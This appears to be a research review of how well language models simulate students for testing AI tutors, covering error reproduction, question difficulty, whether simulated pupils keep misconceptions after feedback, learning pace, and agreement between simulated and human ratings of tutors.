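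In such a replay, each assistant continues a conversation that it might have handled differently from the start. An assistant that had taught borrowing well in its second message would not have reached a turn 5 where the pupil still answers 214. To measure that advantage, the tester also has to let each assistant conduct the whole conversation.

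## Do simulated students talk and make mistakes like real ones?

Simulated students can write individual wrong answers that people mistake for those of real students. Over a whole conversation, though, they are usually too fluent, too persistent and too often right. The most direct way to check a simulator is to stop a real conversation just before the student's next message, have the simulator write that message, and compare it with what the student actually wrote.

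### Predicting a real pupil's next message

*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* did this with 382 mathematics conversations from Eedi that the researchers had kept out of training. Suppose the tutor asks our pupil for 182 − 125 and the pupil writes "63". Seven measures compare the simulator's message with the real one:

1. Does it make the same kind of move, in this case answering a maths question? The other kinds are saying "I don't understand", asking for information, acknowledging the tutor, and going off topic.
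2. Is it also wrong?
3. Does it contain the same error? Another "63" would count, but "67" would not.
4. Does it change an estimate of the pupil's knowledge by a similar amount?
5. How close is it in meaning?
6. How much of the wording is the same?
7. How probable does it make the tutor's actual next message?

The fifth and sixth both concern language, so the seven measures cover six aspects of a student's behaviour. These are the results for the first three:

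| Simulator | Same kind of move | Both right or both wrong | Same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, simple prompt | 50% | 59% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4.1, personality ratings | 53% | 60% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5 mini, reasoning | 58% | 59% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4.1, summary of the conversation | 51% | 68% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned | 66% | 56% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned with preference training | 68% | 58% | 5.3% |

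With a simple prompt, GPT-4.1 reproduced about one error in 45. The best fine-tuned model, which is much smaller, reproduced one in 12. With the summary, which could reveal the pupil's error outright, GPT-4.1 did far better but still reproduced only one in five. The fine-tuned models also did better than the prompted ones on the other four measures, though only slightly on the last.

Three people who had taught or tutored mathematics compared 190 of the pupils' messages with replies from three of the simulators, without knowing which simulator had written which reply. They judged that the simulator made the same error as the pupil in 4.1% of cases with the simple prompt, 6.1% with the larger fine-tuned model and 24.5% with the summary. These percentages fit 2, 3 and 12 matches among 49 wrong answers, so the check confirms the summary's advantage but can't show which of the other two is better.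 The automatic scoring agreed well with the human labels.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones don't necessarily imitate students better. When Duan and colleagues prompted GPT-5.4, it made the same kind of move as the real student in at most half of turns.

### How a simulator can score well by being right

Prompted models were slightly better than fine-tuned ones at matching whether the real pupil's answer was right or wrong, because both the prompted models and the pupils mostly answered correctly.

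Suppose a pupil answers six questions out of ten correctly. A simulator that is always right agrees with the pupil on those six and scores 60%, although it never makes a mistake. A second simulator also gets six in ten right, but on random questions. On average it scores

$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 52\%$$

The second simulator matches the pupil's true success rate but still gets the lower score. Similarly, the fine-tuned models' mix of right and wrong answers was much closer to that of real pupils, though they too were right more often than the pupils were.

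No simulator could score 100% on these measures, because students are partly unpredictable. Suppose our pupil, asked the same question in the same state, would write "63" seven times out of ten and "idk" the other three. The best prediction is then always "63", which will be correct only 70% of the time. Nobody knows the real ceiling, since nobody can ask the same child the same question in the same state twice. The 8.2% for fine-tuning is therefore less bad than it looks, but a higher score is possible, since Duan and colleagues reached 15% by also using the student's earlier work.

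A simulated message can differ from the real one and still be something a student might write. For a tester who wants a believable student rather than a copy of a particular child, overall patterns, such as how often simulated students are wrong and how long their messages are, matter more than whether each message matches the original.

### Messages that are too long or too short

Real pupils on Eedi wrote 4.1 words per message on average. GPT-4.1, given a similar conversation as an example, averaged 10.9, and the larger fine-tuned model averaged 2.3. When one tutor asked whether a pupil was happy to enter an answer, the pupil replied "yes". A fine-tuned model wrote "yes thank you", and GPT-5 mini wrote "Yes, thanks — I'll enter D."

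The fine-tuned models wrote such short messages partly because the researchers had them always choose the most probable words. Since 62% of real messages contain three words or fewer, the most probable message is nearly always short. When the researchers let the models choose words at random in proportion to their probability, the messages became longer and more varied, but the scores fell. The settings that best predict a pupil's next message may therefore produce shorter and less varied messages than a tester would want.

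The length of a simulated pupil's answers affects how hard the assistant's job is. If the pupil writes "63", the assistant has to ask how the pupil got there. If the pupil writes "I got 63 because 5 is bigger than 2, so I took the 2 away from the 5", the pupil has already revealed the misconception, and the assistant will seem better at diagnosis than it is.

The prompted models also asked for information more often than real pupils. They less often said they didn't understand, simply acknowledged the tutor, or chatted about something else. The fine-tuned models were closer to real pupils in most of these ways but hardly ever asked questions. Both kinds of model wrote in much the same way whichever pupil they were playing, while some real pupils were talkative, some curt, and some sounded helpless throughout.

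### What teachers noticed

For *Can LLMs Effectively Simulate Human Learners?* (2025), Martynova, Macina and colleagues interviewed 12 teachers who had tutored simulated sixth-graders for MathDial, a collection of 2,861 conversations. GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, played the students, so some of the teachers' complaints may no longer apply.

The teachers found the simulated students' language too complex and too full of formulas. Eight of the 12 saw no particularly emotional responses, though nearly all of them thought this might be because they could only read text. Eight also said that some of their real pupils give up or go quiet when they can't solve a problem, but the simulated students never did. "There was always a reattempt," one teacher said. Another objected that a human student wouldn't immediately abandon a solution. In some conversations the student's knowledge jumped ahead instead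 of building gradually, which left the teacher little to do.

The simulated students also talked too much. They contributed 68% of the words in their conversations, compared with 12% to 34% for students in several collections of real teaching. Those collections covered mathematics classes and language lessons, so the comparison isn't exact. But in Eedi's one-to-one mathematics tutoring, students contributed about 22% of the text, based on message lengths.

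The simulated students sometimes lost track of the conversation or contradicted themselves, and most of the teachers said that children do this too. They also found it familiar when a simulated student got stuck on the same wrong solution.

The teachers who took part in MathDial rated 79% of the conversations as typical of a sixth-grader, but the ratings may partly reflect how well the lesson went. The student's confusion was resolved in 83% of the conversations rated typical and only 43% of the others, which also ran longer. A teacher might therefore rate a student as typical because the student learned quickly, which struggling students often don't.

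Martynova and colleagues report that the simulated students in their study asked too few questions, whereas the prompted models on Eedi asked too many. The two studies used different models, prompts and comparisons, so a developer can't assume that every simulator needs the same correction.

### Revising a program after feedback

Students in programming courses submit one attempt after another, which leaves a detailed record of how they respond to help. *PARASTUDENT* (Niousha, Miroyan and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) used submissions from an introductory course at the University of California, Berkeley, where students could resubmit as often as they liked and an AI tutor commented on every failed attempt. The researchers fine-tuned two small models on 6,911 submissions from one semester, then had the models predict the next attempts of students in a different semester.

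Real students began by passing few of the automatic tests, improved gradually, and then jumped to a high pass rate on their last attempt. Simulators that relied on prompting passed most tests from the start. On problems that were not in the training data, the share of tests that GPT-5's code passed differed from the real student's by 58 percentage points on average. The gaps were 27 and 29 points for the two fine-tuned models. GPT-5's code also broke fewer of the usual style rules than the students' code did.

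The study then measured *uptake*, what students do with the tutor's advice. For every sentence of feedback, an LLM judge decided whether the student's next attempt responded to it and, if so, whether the student applied it correctly. Real students often respond to advice but get the change partly wrong.

Niousha and colleagues tested whether the simulators could tell which students would apply feedback more successfully than the median. Suppose we pick one student who did and one who didn't. The table shows the probability that the simulator gives the first one the higher score, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

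| Simulator | Responds to feedback | Applies it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Three prompted models, including GPT-5 | 0.76–0.77 | 0.51–0.58 |
| Better fine-tuned model | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The prompted models predicted fairly well which students would respond to the feedback, but could barely predict which would apply it correctly. This is consistent with the models' high pass rates and would make them a poor choice for comparing AI tutors.

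The fine-tuned models' advantage was found in a single course, and the models, like Duan and colleagues' simulator, started each prediction from the student's real earlier work. The researchers therefore recommend using their simulator before tests with real students, to decide which feedback an instructor should review first.

### Finding the same questions hard

A simulated student should also struggle with the questions that real students find difficult. A child who has just learned to borrow may solve 182 − 125 but fail on 503 − 267, where the column to borrow from contains a 0. A language model can solve both easily, so it can't draw on its own difficulties to simulate the child's.

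*Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) tested 11 models on 489 multiple-choice questions from a national test in the United States and used item response theory to place the models on the same ability scale as real students. The table shows the mathematics percentiles of five models, with an ordinary prompt and with an instruction to answer like an average student in the grade being tested. A model that imitated the average student perfectly would be at the 50th percentile.

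| Model | Grade 4 | Grade 8 | Grade 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 99 → 98 | 99 → 100 | 95 → 99 |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 100 → 75 | 100 → 94 | 99 → 98 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 89 → 45 | 71 → 12 | 80 → 46 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 → 19 | 99 → 23 | 96 → 30 |
| Mistral 7B | 64 → 59 | 44 → 49 | 64 → 58 |

OpenAI's o3-mini scored near the top whatever its instructions. Qwen performed like a weak student instead of an average one. GPT-3.5 came close to an average student in grades 4 and 12 but not in grade 8, so a tester who checked only grade 4 or grade 12 could have trusted it wrongly. Mistral came close even without instructions, probably because it was bad at mathematics. No combination of model and prompt worked reliably across both subjects and all grades.

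Even a model at the 50th percentile might miss different questions than real students at that level do. *How AI Simulations Match Up to Real Students* (Sparks, 2025) quotes Kochmar as saying that simulated students "fail in different ways than humans". The percentiles can't show this, because they depend only on whether answers were right.

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 21 models estimate the difficulty of individual questions from American medical licensing exams, Cambridge English reading tests, and two parts of the SAT college admission test. All the questions had difficulty ratings based on real test-takers. The correlation between the models' estimates and these ratings averaged only 0.28, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. GPT-5 scored 0.34, below the older GPT-4.1 at 0.44.

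The models also took the tests. Of the third of medical questions that people found hardest, 70% were answered correctly by more than 90% of the models. For SAT mathematics, the figure was 32%. Telling a model to answer like a weak student typically changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. GPT-4o did slightly better on the medical questions when playing a weak student.

Differences in wording may partly explain why such a prompt did almost nothing here but moved Qwen from the 100th percentile to the 19th in the other study. The prompts that Li and colleagues used included little about what weak students are like. Srivatsa and colleagues got their largest effect with their most detailed prompt, in which they told the model to consider first whether an average student would get the question right and, if not, to choose the most likely wrong answer. A model following that prompt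 is predicting a student's answer, which may be easier than trying to solve the problem badly.

### Wrong answers that pass for real

The best evidence for simulated students comes from work on single mistakes. Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, told five models to write short programs that run but contain exactly one logical error. The researchers mixed 196 programs by Claude Sonnet 4 with 205 incorrect programs by real undergraduates. Two annotators split the programs between them and judged each one without knowing its source.

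The annotators thought humans had written 84% of Claude's programs. They also rated its errors as more plausible than the real ones (4.27 out of 5 compared with 3.78). Keramati and colleagues conclude that the synthetic errors are functionally indistinguishable from real ones.

That claim is stronger than the evidence allows, because the researchers don't report how often the annotators took the real programs for human work. If that figure was also 84%, the annotators couldn't tell the two apart, but if it was 98%, they often could. The difference in plausibility is a clue to who wrote a program, because Claude's errors looked more like textbook mistakes. Nearly half of them were faulty conditions, such as a wrong test in an "if" statement, compared with a quarter of the students' errors. 28% of the students' programs fitted none of the seven named types of error, often because they contained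 several faults or took the wrong approach altogether. The figure for Claude's programs was only 7%. The researchers call the model an "idealized novice".

The result also depends on the model. The study counted the changes needed to make each synthetic program's structure match that of the most similar real program. Claude's programs needed about 16 changes on average with its best prompt, but GPT-5's needed at least 80. Both were leading models in 2025, so general ability doesn't explain the gap. Most models were also less student-like on the problems students struggled with most.

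Still, these results show that a language model can write a convincing mistake. The 2.2% from the tutoring conversations comes from a different task. The simulator on Eedi had to make the same mistake as one particular pupil, while a synthetic program passes if some student might have written it. The programming prompt also told the model to make an error. In a conversation, the simulator has to produce errors at the right times without that instruction, and prompted models give correct answers too often.

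A conversation also gives a judge more evidence than a single message. If each message had an independent 84% chance of passing as human, ten messages would all pass only 17% of the time. Each message also has to fit what came before. "63" is a convincing answer from our pupil, and so is "oh wait, I need to borrow", but the second is unconvincing if the tutor has only said "hmm". Similarly, 30 simulated pupils who all answer 63 would each be believable, but not as a class, because real classes also contain children who write 67 or 60, make a slip, or leave the question blank.

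Käser and Alexandron (2023), in *Simulated Learners in Educational Technology*, proposed a common standard for simulated learners based on the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. A standard might help, since only 3% of the earlier studies they reviewed validated their model after building it, according to Martynova and colleagues. The programming study resembles such a test, but its judge sees only one program at a time. To test a simulated student who talks with an assistant, the judge would need to see whole conversations. The choice of judge also matters. SimulatorArena, a 2025 test of simulated users, used a language model as the judge, but *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* cautions that models may be worse than people at spotting simulated students.

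### Learners whom simulators represent worst

Simulators seem to be worst at imitating the students who struggle most. A student who is usually right is easy to imitate because language models are usually right too. Prompted models too rarely make many mistakes, say "I don't get it" or stop trying, as struggling students do. In programming, Claude seldom produced messy attempts with several faults.

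Age may matter too. The 11 models that Srivatsa and colleagues tested in reading were on average 31 percentile points away from the average student in grade 4, even when told to imitate the right grade, but only 15 points away in grade 12. In mathematics, the gap was 28 to 30 points in every grade.

There is much less evidence about disability and language. Some of the teachers interviewed about MathDial mentioned pupils with dyslexia, pupils who don't speak, and pupils whose first language isn't English. One teacher thought a simulated student had misread a problem much as pupils with dyslexia do, but nobody had designed it to do that, and a chance resemblance doesn't make it a good model of dyslexia. The pupils in the Eedi conversations were all from the United Kingdom, and the anonymized data contain nothing about their backgrounds, so researchers can't use them to check whether a simulator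 is less accurate for groups such as children still learning English.

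## Do simulated students keep a misconception until it is addressed?

A language model playing a confused pupil will usually correct itself after any sign that it is wrong, even if the advice concerns a mistake it hasn't made. Developers can train or constrain a simulated student to be more selective, but nobody has yet compared the resulting students with real pupils.

### Playing someone who knows less

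Yuan and colleagues describe a competence paradox, in which a model that can subtract cannot lose that ability on request. They add that developers train these models to be helpful and to correct themselves, which makes a simulated pupil even more likely to move towards the right answer.

Yuan and colleagues derive three requirements from this. First, the student must apply its misconception wherever it is relevant, so our pupil should get 63 for 182 − 125 and 214 for 364 − 178. Second, its mistakes and explanations must follow from its stated gaps and stay the same across equivalent problems and over a whole conversation. If the pupil takes 125 apples from 182, the answer should still be 63, and the reason should still be that 5 is bigger than 2. Third, the student must otherwise perform at its assumed level, without expert shortcuts or random blunders. Our pupil should get 189 − 125 right,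 but shouldn't discover the error in 182 − 125 by adding 125 back to 63.

Simple role-play often fails at the first step because the simulated student makes too few mistakes. *HACHIMI-II* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model. The model wrote the learner's message at moments in two collections of real mathematics tutoring where the learner had made an error. With four role-play methods, it made no error at 82% to 93% of these moments. On the science section of Brazil's national school exam, the weakest third of real students answered 22% of questions correctly, while role-played versions of the same students answered 78% to 83%.

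### Three kinds of feedback on the same mistake

*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* tests what happens after the mistake. The researchers told a model that it was a student who believed its answer was correct, and gave it a problem, a wrong answer and a comment from a teacher. The teacher then asked what the student now thought the answer was. Each wrong answer came from a known misconception, and each student received three kinds of comment in separate conversations. For our pupil, they might be:

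- *Targeted feedback* addresses the pupil's actual misconception: "You took the smaller digit from the larger one. Does it matter which is on top?"
- *Misaligned feedback* addresses a different one: "When you borrow, remember to take one off the next column."
- *Generic feedback* was the same sentence every time: "That's not the right answer. Can you try again?"

None of the comments was supposed to reveal the answer. A *flip* is a change to the correct answer, and $F_T$, $F_M$ and $F_G$ are the shares of students who flip after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback. The Selective Flip Score is

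$$\text{SFS} = F_T - \frac{F_M + F_G}{2}$$

A simulated student scores 1 if it flips after all targeted feedback and at no other time. It scores 0 if it always flips or never flips.

The researchers built about 1,000 cases from each of two sources: MalruleLib, which generates wrong answers from faulty rules, and multiple-choice questions from Eedi, whose wrong options have misconception labels. They tested seven open models with between 4 and 120 billion parameters. The flip rates in this table are for MalruleLib:

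| Model | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | SFS, MalruleLib | SFS, Eedi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3 4B | 94% | 93% | 92% | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3 80B, standard | 95% | 94% | 93% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 80B, reasoning | 96% | 95% | 95% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95% | 94% | 92% | 0.02 | 0.01 |
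| GPT-OSS 120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Five of the seven models corrected themselves more than nine times out of ten whatever the teacher said. A second prompt asked the student to consider whether the feedback matched how it had approached the problem. This prompt raised the scores of both Llama models to 0.14 on MalruleLib and made almost no difference to the others. The gain came mainly from the models correcting themselves less often after generic feedback. The 70B model still corrected itself 91% of the time when the teacher addressed the right misconception and 89% when the teacher addressed the wrong one.

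### Why better problem-solvers did worse

The researchers used the flip rate after generic feedback as a measure of ability, since a student who is only told to try again has to solve the problem alone. The higher this rate, the lower the SFS. A model that can solve the problem unaided gains nothing from a good diagnosis by the teacher. Part of this relationship is arithmetic, because a higher $F_G$ lowers the SFS in the formula. But the explanation also fits the table, where size matters less than skill. Qwen3 4B, the smallest model, solved nearly everything on its second attempt and was less selective than a Llama model more than 17 times its size.

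To test whether the models gave up the mistake because they had never committed to it, the researchers had each simulated student explain its wrong answer in one sentence before giving it feedback. Several of the stronger models gave coherent explanations that matched the intended misconception, according to an LLM judge, but then dropped the idea as readily as before. Explaining the error was an ordinary writing task for these models, and nothing made their next message consistent with the explanation. Some weaker models became even less selective, and Qwen3 4B more often got confused or switched to a different wrong answer.

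In one conversation, the simulated student recognized its mistake without the teacher addressing it. The problem was to solve |x + 1| = −14, which has no solution because an absolute value is never negative. The student had answered 13. In the misaligned version, the teacher talked only about keeping x + 1 together inside the bars, but the student, played by the Qwen3 reasoning model, replied that it had "totally forgot that absolute value can never be negative".

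Someone reading only that reply would probably take it for a learner's sudden insight. In most flips the student gave a plausible explanation, and the stronger models seldom just said "you're right". "Sycophantic" is therefore a slightly misleading word for the fault, because the models were solving the problem again more than they were flattering the teacher.

### Two assistants with almost the same score

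Suppose assistant A diagnoses the misconception correctly in 90% of conversations and assistant B in 50%. In the rest, both address the wrong misconception. If an assistant is right with probability $p$, its students succeed at a rate of $pF_T + (1-p)F_M$. The gap between the two assistants is therefore

$$(0.9 - 0.5)(F_T - F_M) = 0.4\,(F_T - F_M)$$

The table compares the student played by Llama 3.3 70B with a hypothetical one that usually keeps its misconception until it is addressed. The last column gives a standard estimate of how many conversations per assistant are needed for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

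| Simulated student | $F_T$ | $F_M$ | Success with A | Success with B | Gap | Conversations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, faithful | 0.80 | 0.10 | 73% | 45% | 0.28 | About 45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.89 | 90.8% | 90.0% | 0.008 | About 21,000 |

With the Llama student, a tester would almost certainly conclude that the two assistants were equally good, even though one misdiagnoses half its students. Both would also look better than they did with the faithful student. With GPT-OSS 120B as the student, even larger differences between assistants would be hard to see. An assistant that only ever said "try again" would succeed with 93% of its students, compared with 96% for one that always diagnosed correctly.

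The calculation uses only $F_T$ and $F_M$, so the SFS can overstate how useful a simulated student is for this purpose. Llama 3.3 70B scores 0.10 mostly because it flips less after generic feedback. The difference between targeted and misaligned feedback never exceeded 0.07 for any model, prompt or dataset in the study, so the gap between A and B would be at most 0.028. A tester can avoid the problem by grading the assistant's diagnosis directly, but then the student's recovery no longer serves as evidence.

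Tests that leave out the misaligned and generic feedback conditions can reward simulated students for accepting every correction. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StudentSim*, trained simulated chess players, language learners and mathematics students on the records of individual people. They scored each simulator on how closely it matched the person's own answers and on how often it reached the correct answer after guidance. In chess, GPT-5.4 with a role-play prompt scored 0.23 on matching and 0.72 after guidance, while the trained simulators scored 0.51 and 0.91. The improvement in matching is good evidence that the trained simulators are closer to real players. The improvement after guidance is harder to interpret, because Yang and colleagues compared the simulator's new move with a chess engine's recommendation, not with the real player's move after advice. A simulated player who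 accepts every suggestion would get full marks, and Llama 3.3 70B's flip rate of 91% after targeted feedback would also look excellent on such a measure.

### What the near-zero scores leave open

The models in the feedback experiment had their wrong answer but were not told the misconception behind it. It may seem unfair to expect them to keep that misconception, especially since one wrong answer can have several causes. Our pupil's 63 fits Smaller-From-Larger, but a model might treat it as a slip, which a pupil should correct when told to try again.

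This objection is somewhat convincing for the weaker models, but less so for those that described the intended misconception correctly and still abandoned it one message later. Naming the misconception in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will keep it, since Raphael, the simulated third-grader, broke the rule in his own profile. But the experiment didn't test the same seven models with their misconception named in the prompt, so it can't show how much that would help.

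One model, GPT-OSS 120B, generated all the targeted and misaligned feedback and also classified the students' replies. Some misaligned comments may have been more useful than intended. For example, telling a student to treat x + 1 as a unit is sound advice about that equation, and a real learner who looked again might notice the negative number. That could explain some flips after misaligned feedback, but not why most models flipped just as often after a sentence with no mathematics.

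The most serious gap is that no real students took part, so nobody knows what a human SFS would be, though it is unlikely to be 1. Some pupils would catch a slip when told to try again, and a pupil who rules out their first choice on a four-option question has a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. Others wouldn't understand even the right explanation, at least not from the teacher's one to three sentences. Niousha and colleagues found that real programming students often respond to advice but apply it partly wrongly. If real pupils had rates of 50%, 25% and 20%, their score would be about 0.28, and a simulated student with a score of 0.9 would be too selective. The experiment is still strong evidence that these simulated students ignore the content of feedback, because no plausible group of struggling pupils would correct 93% of their mistakes after "try again".

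### Making the student hold on

The same researchers tried to train the fault away in Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. They had GPT-4o-mini write thousands of example replies in which students corrected themselves after targeted feedback, and otherwise kept their answer, pushed back or expressed confusion. Fine-tuning on these examples raised the SFS by the following amounts:

| Model | MalruleLib | Eedi |
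|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | +0.555 | +0.250 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.447 | +0.090 |

The gains were smaller on Eedi, where the misconceptions are more finely divided and therefore easier to confuse. A further round of reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out replies and receives a reward for good ones, helped in most cases. The model gained a point for flipping after targeted feedback and lost one for not flipping. After the other two kinds of feedback, it lost half a point for flipping and gained half a point for holding on. The average reward is two thirds of the SFS, so this training directly optimizes the score used to evaluate it. Much of the improvement carried over when the researchers trained on one dataset and tested on the other, which suggests that the models learned more than memorized answers. However, the training data contained no real students' reactions, so the models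 learned the researchers' idea of how a student should react.

*AdaTutor* (Ambati, Srivastava and Chaturvedi, 2026) keeps a simulated student's misconception in a record outside the conversation. The record lists each skill that a problem needs as mastered, unmastered or subject to a particular wrong belief. After every tutor message, one request to a language model updates the record if needed, and a second produces the student's reply from it. The researchers tried five kinds of feedback on 40 simulated students, each with one gap or misconception relevant to the problem. The record changed in all 40 cases after relevant feedback, and in none after irrelevant or misaligned feedback, a request to try again, or the bare answer. Students who had just been told the answer gave it correctly 82.5% of the time, but only 7.5% succeeded when they tried the problem again without it. Our pupil should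 likewise keep the misconception after being told "57".

The perfect separation is less impressive because the model is prompted to leave the record unchanged after praise, a retry request, irrelevant feedback or a bare answer. The experiment shows that a model can reliably apply this rule to clear cases, but it doesn't show that children follow it.

The rule also affects which tutors do well. A missing skill counts as mastered only once the tutor has supplied the method or helped the student derive it. On a set of grade-school word problems, simulated students solved 4% at the start. After up to five tutor messages, they solved 66% with a tutor that always gave worked examples, 8% with one that gave only brief hints, and 7% with one that only asked them to explain their reasoning. Hints and questions may be that weak for beginners, but a simulated student that can learn only from a method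 the tutor lays out would produce the same result. A different and equally plausible rule might have ranked the tutors differently.

Even when the record is correct, the simulated student's replies can show knowledge it isn't supposed to have. An LLM judge checked 270 first replies from students with several difficulties. When a reply reached a step that needed one of the affected skills, it was consistent with the assigned gap or misconception only 64% of the time. The figure was 89% in the experiment with one difficulty per student, so a simulated student with a single misconception may be easier to keep in role.

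Jiang and colleagues argue that asking a model to act like a weak student requires it to suppress what it knows, while asking it to predict what a particular student will do uses that knowledge. To predict that a learner will average two speeds wrongly, for example, the model has to know how to average them correctly. Their system infers the learner's state from past work, predicts the next error, and uses the prediction to limit what the simulated student may write. It made errors at 52% of the moments where real learners had erred in one tutoring collection and 76% in the other, compared with at most 18% for role-play. It reproduced the same type of error in 31.5% and 56.5% of cases. It also made many errors that the learners hadn't. The published scores imply that only about a quarter of its errors in the second collection matched a real one. Each prediction started from the real conversation,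 as with Duan and colleagues' simulator, so the study doesn't show how long such a student would keep a misconception.

A more drastic approach is to damage the model's knowledge. Song, Guo and Lin (2026), in *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, did this to a small open model, Mistral 7B, with questions on Python programming. The model answered about 85% of questions correctly at first, but fewer than half after the researchers made it unlearn 40% or more of the questions on the chosen topics. They taught it to prefer several plausible wrong answers per question, so the result was closer to general ignorance than to a single consistent false belief like our pupil's.

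### Learning at a human pace

A simulated student who keeps a misconception until it gets the right explanation may still learn too quickly afterwards. The usual check is a *learning curve*, which plots how often learners make errors on their first, second and later opportunities to practise a skill. *TutorGym* (Weitekamp, Siddiqui and MacLellan, 2025) compared curves for 192 real learners with those for GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 3.5, both from 2024. The models worked through 30 topics in existing tutoring software, with about 3 to 10 problems in each. Every step they tried was added to their prompt and marked right or wrong, so they could use it on later problems.

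Weitekamp and colleagues call the fall in the models' average error rates "qualitatively quite similar" to the human curve, but they don't conclude that the models learned mathematics as people do. The models had already seen more mathematics problems in training than a person would solve in a lifetime, and nothing in them changed permanently during the test. The researchers suspect that the earlier examples mainly showed the models where to type each answer and in which order. If so, the two curves have similar shapes for different reasons, and a tester who relied on the match could end up measuring how well an assistant explains the software.

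Programs that learn explicit rules are a fairer comparison, since they start without the procedure. Weitekamp, MacLellan and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposed Inductive Procedure Learning*, tested a version of the Apprentice Learner. It learns each skill in three parts: how to calculate a value, where on the page to find the numbers, and when to apply the step. For borrowing, these would be adding ten to the top digit, finding the two digits in the column, and checking that the top one is smaller. This table shows how many fraction problems different learners needed before their error rate fell below 10%:

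| Learner | Problems needed |
|---|---|
| People | About 9–14 |
| Rule-learning program | 20 |
| Decision tree, a simpler rule learner | 1,944 |
| Neural network with reinforcement learning | 11,315 |

The human figure includes an adjustment of six problems, because the people had already learned something before the software began recording them. The rule-learning program was therefore only close to human speed, and it pulled ahead of people once its error rate was below 10%. It learned only from worked examples and from marks for right or wrong. Like Sierra, it can't learn from a tutor's explanation in words, so it couldn't take the feedback test.

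Simulated students that can follow an explanation may need far less practice than real students. Ambati and colleagues gave each of 40 simulated students one piece of relevant feedback, deleted the conversation, and set them new problems on the same skill. The students' success rate rose from 5% to 68%. Weitekamp and colleagues report that real students typically need up to a dozen opportunities to master a skill in tutoring software. The two figures measure different things, but such a large jump after one message suggests that an assistant would need less patience with these simulated students than with real ones.

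## Do verdicts reached with simulated users match those of real people?

A simulated student that gives up its misconception too easily could still show which of two assistants is better, as long as it does so equally easily with both. To check this, researchers have real people and simulated users talk to the same assistants, then compare the results. The most direct comparison for tutoring dates from 2025. Other comparisons cover customer service, medical advice and search, with a language model playing the person who needs help.

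### Tutors scored by people and by a simulation

For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations between 107 crowdworkers and nine AI assistants, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In 450 of them the assistant tutored the worker on a mathematics problem, and in the other 459 it helped the worker write a document. The tutoring conversations averaged about eight turns. After each one, the worker scored the assistant from 1 to 10 and submitted an answer to the problem.

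The researchers then had GPT-4o take the worker's place and also act as the judge, scoring each simulated conversation from 1 to 10. The comparison therefore replaces the real learner with a simulated one and the learner's own score with the judge's. On the workers' real conversations, the judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.83 with the workers' own, so some of the disagreement comes from the judge.

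Without a profile of the worker's interaction style, the simulator wrote long, polite messages averaging 90 words, compared with 16 for the workers. When it was given a profile with 17 features, such as message length, how often the worker asked for clarification and how the worker dealt with errors, its messages averaged 24 words and the correlation between simulated and human scores rose from 0.61 to 0.77.

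Those two figures do not compare individual conversations. Dou and colleagues dropped the conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution at once, which left 427. They sorted these by assistant and by three levels of difficulty, which makes 27 groups of about 16 conversations each. They then averaged the scores in each group and compared the order of the 27 averages. Averaging removes much of the chance variation between conversations, so the correlation depends heavily on how much of it the researchers do:

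| What they compared | Without a profile | With a profile |
|---|---|---|
| 427 single conversations | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 27 groups | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| 9 assistants | 0.97 | 0.88 |

The last row shows how closely each simulator's ranking of the assistants matched the human ranking, which is what a developer choosing an assistant needs to know. The simulator without a profile put the nine assistants in almost the same order as people did. Its correlation of 0.97 is equivalent to swapping two pairs of neighbours in the human ranking. Adding the profile lowered the correlation to 0.88, though with only nine assistants the drop could be chance. The correlation between the scores themselves, rather than the ranks, rose from 0.90 to 0.95 with the profile.

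These nine assistants were also fairly easy to rank, because their average scores from people ranged from 5.6 to 8.4. Dou and colleagues later used their best simulator to test 18 assistants on 50 mathematics problems. GPT-5 came first, with a score of 8.89, and its simulated learners answered 90% of the problems correctly. Ten of the 18 scored between 8.56 and 8.89 as tutors, and the comparison with people gives little reason to trust such small differences. These results are from 2025, and newer models have since replaced most of the 18.

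More realistic messages did not guarantee better verdicts. One version of the simulator used a profile of the worker's writing style and a limit on message length. Its conversations were the hardest for an LLM judge to tell from real ones, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.63 with the human scores over the 27 groups.

### Adults who chose their own problems

The workers were experienced users of Amazon's crowdwork platform in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each picked a problem that interested them from a collection of 1,000. They may have found the problem hard, but nobody had established that they held a misconception, and they had no exam to pass. A simulator that predicts what these adults think of a tutor may not predict how our eight-year-old would respond to one.

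The profiles also leaked information, because GPT-4o extracted each one from the conversation that the simulator then had to imitate. Similarly, the summaries in the Eedi study came from the conversations they helped to predict. The profiles describe how the worker expressed frustration and responded to corrections, which both depend partly on how good the tutor was. If a bad tutor annoyed a worker, the profile may have hinted at the low score. Some of the rise from 0.61 to 0.77 could come from such hints. The test of 18 assistants avoided this problem by using the same set of profiles for every assistant, but it had no human scores to check against.

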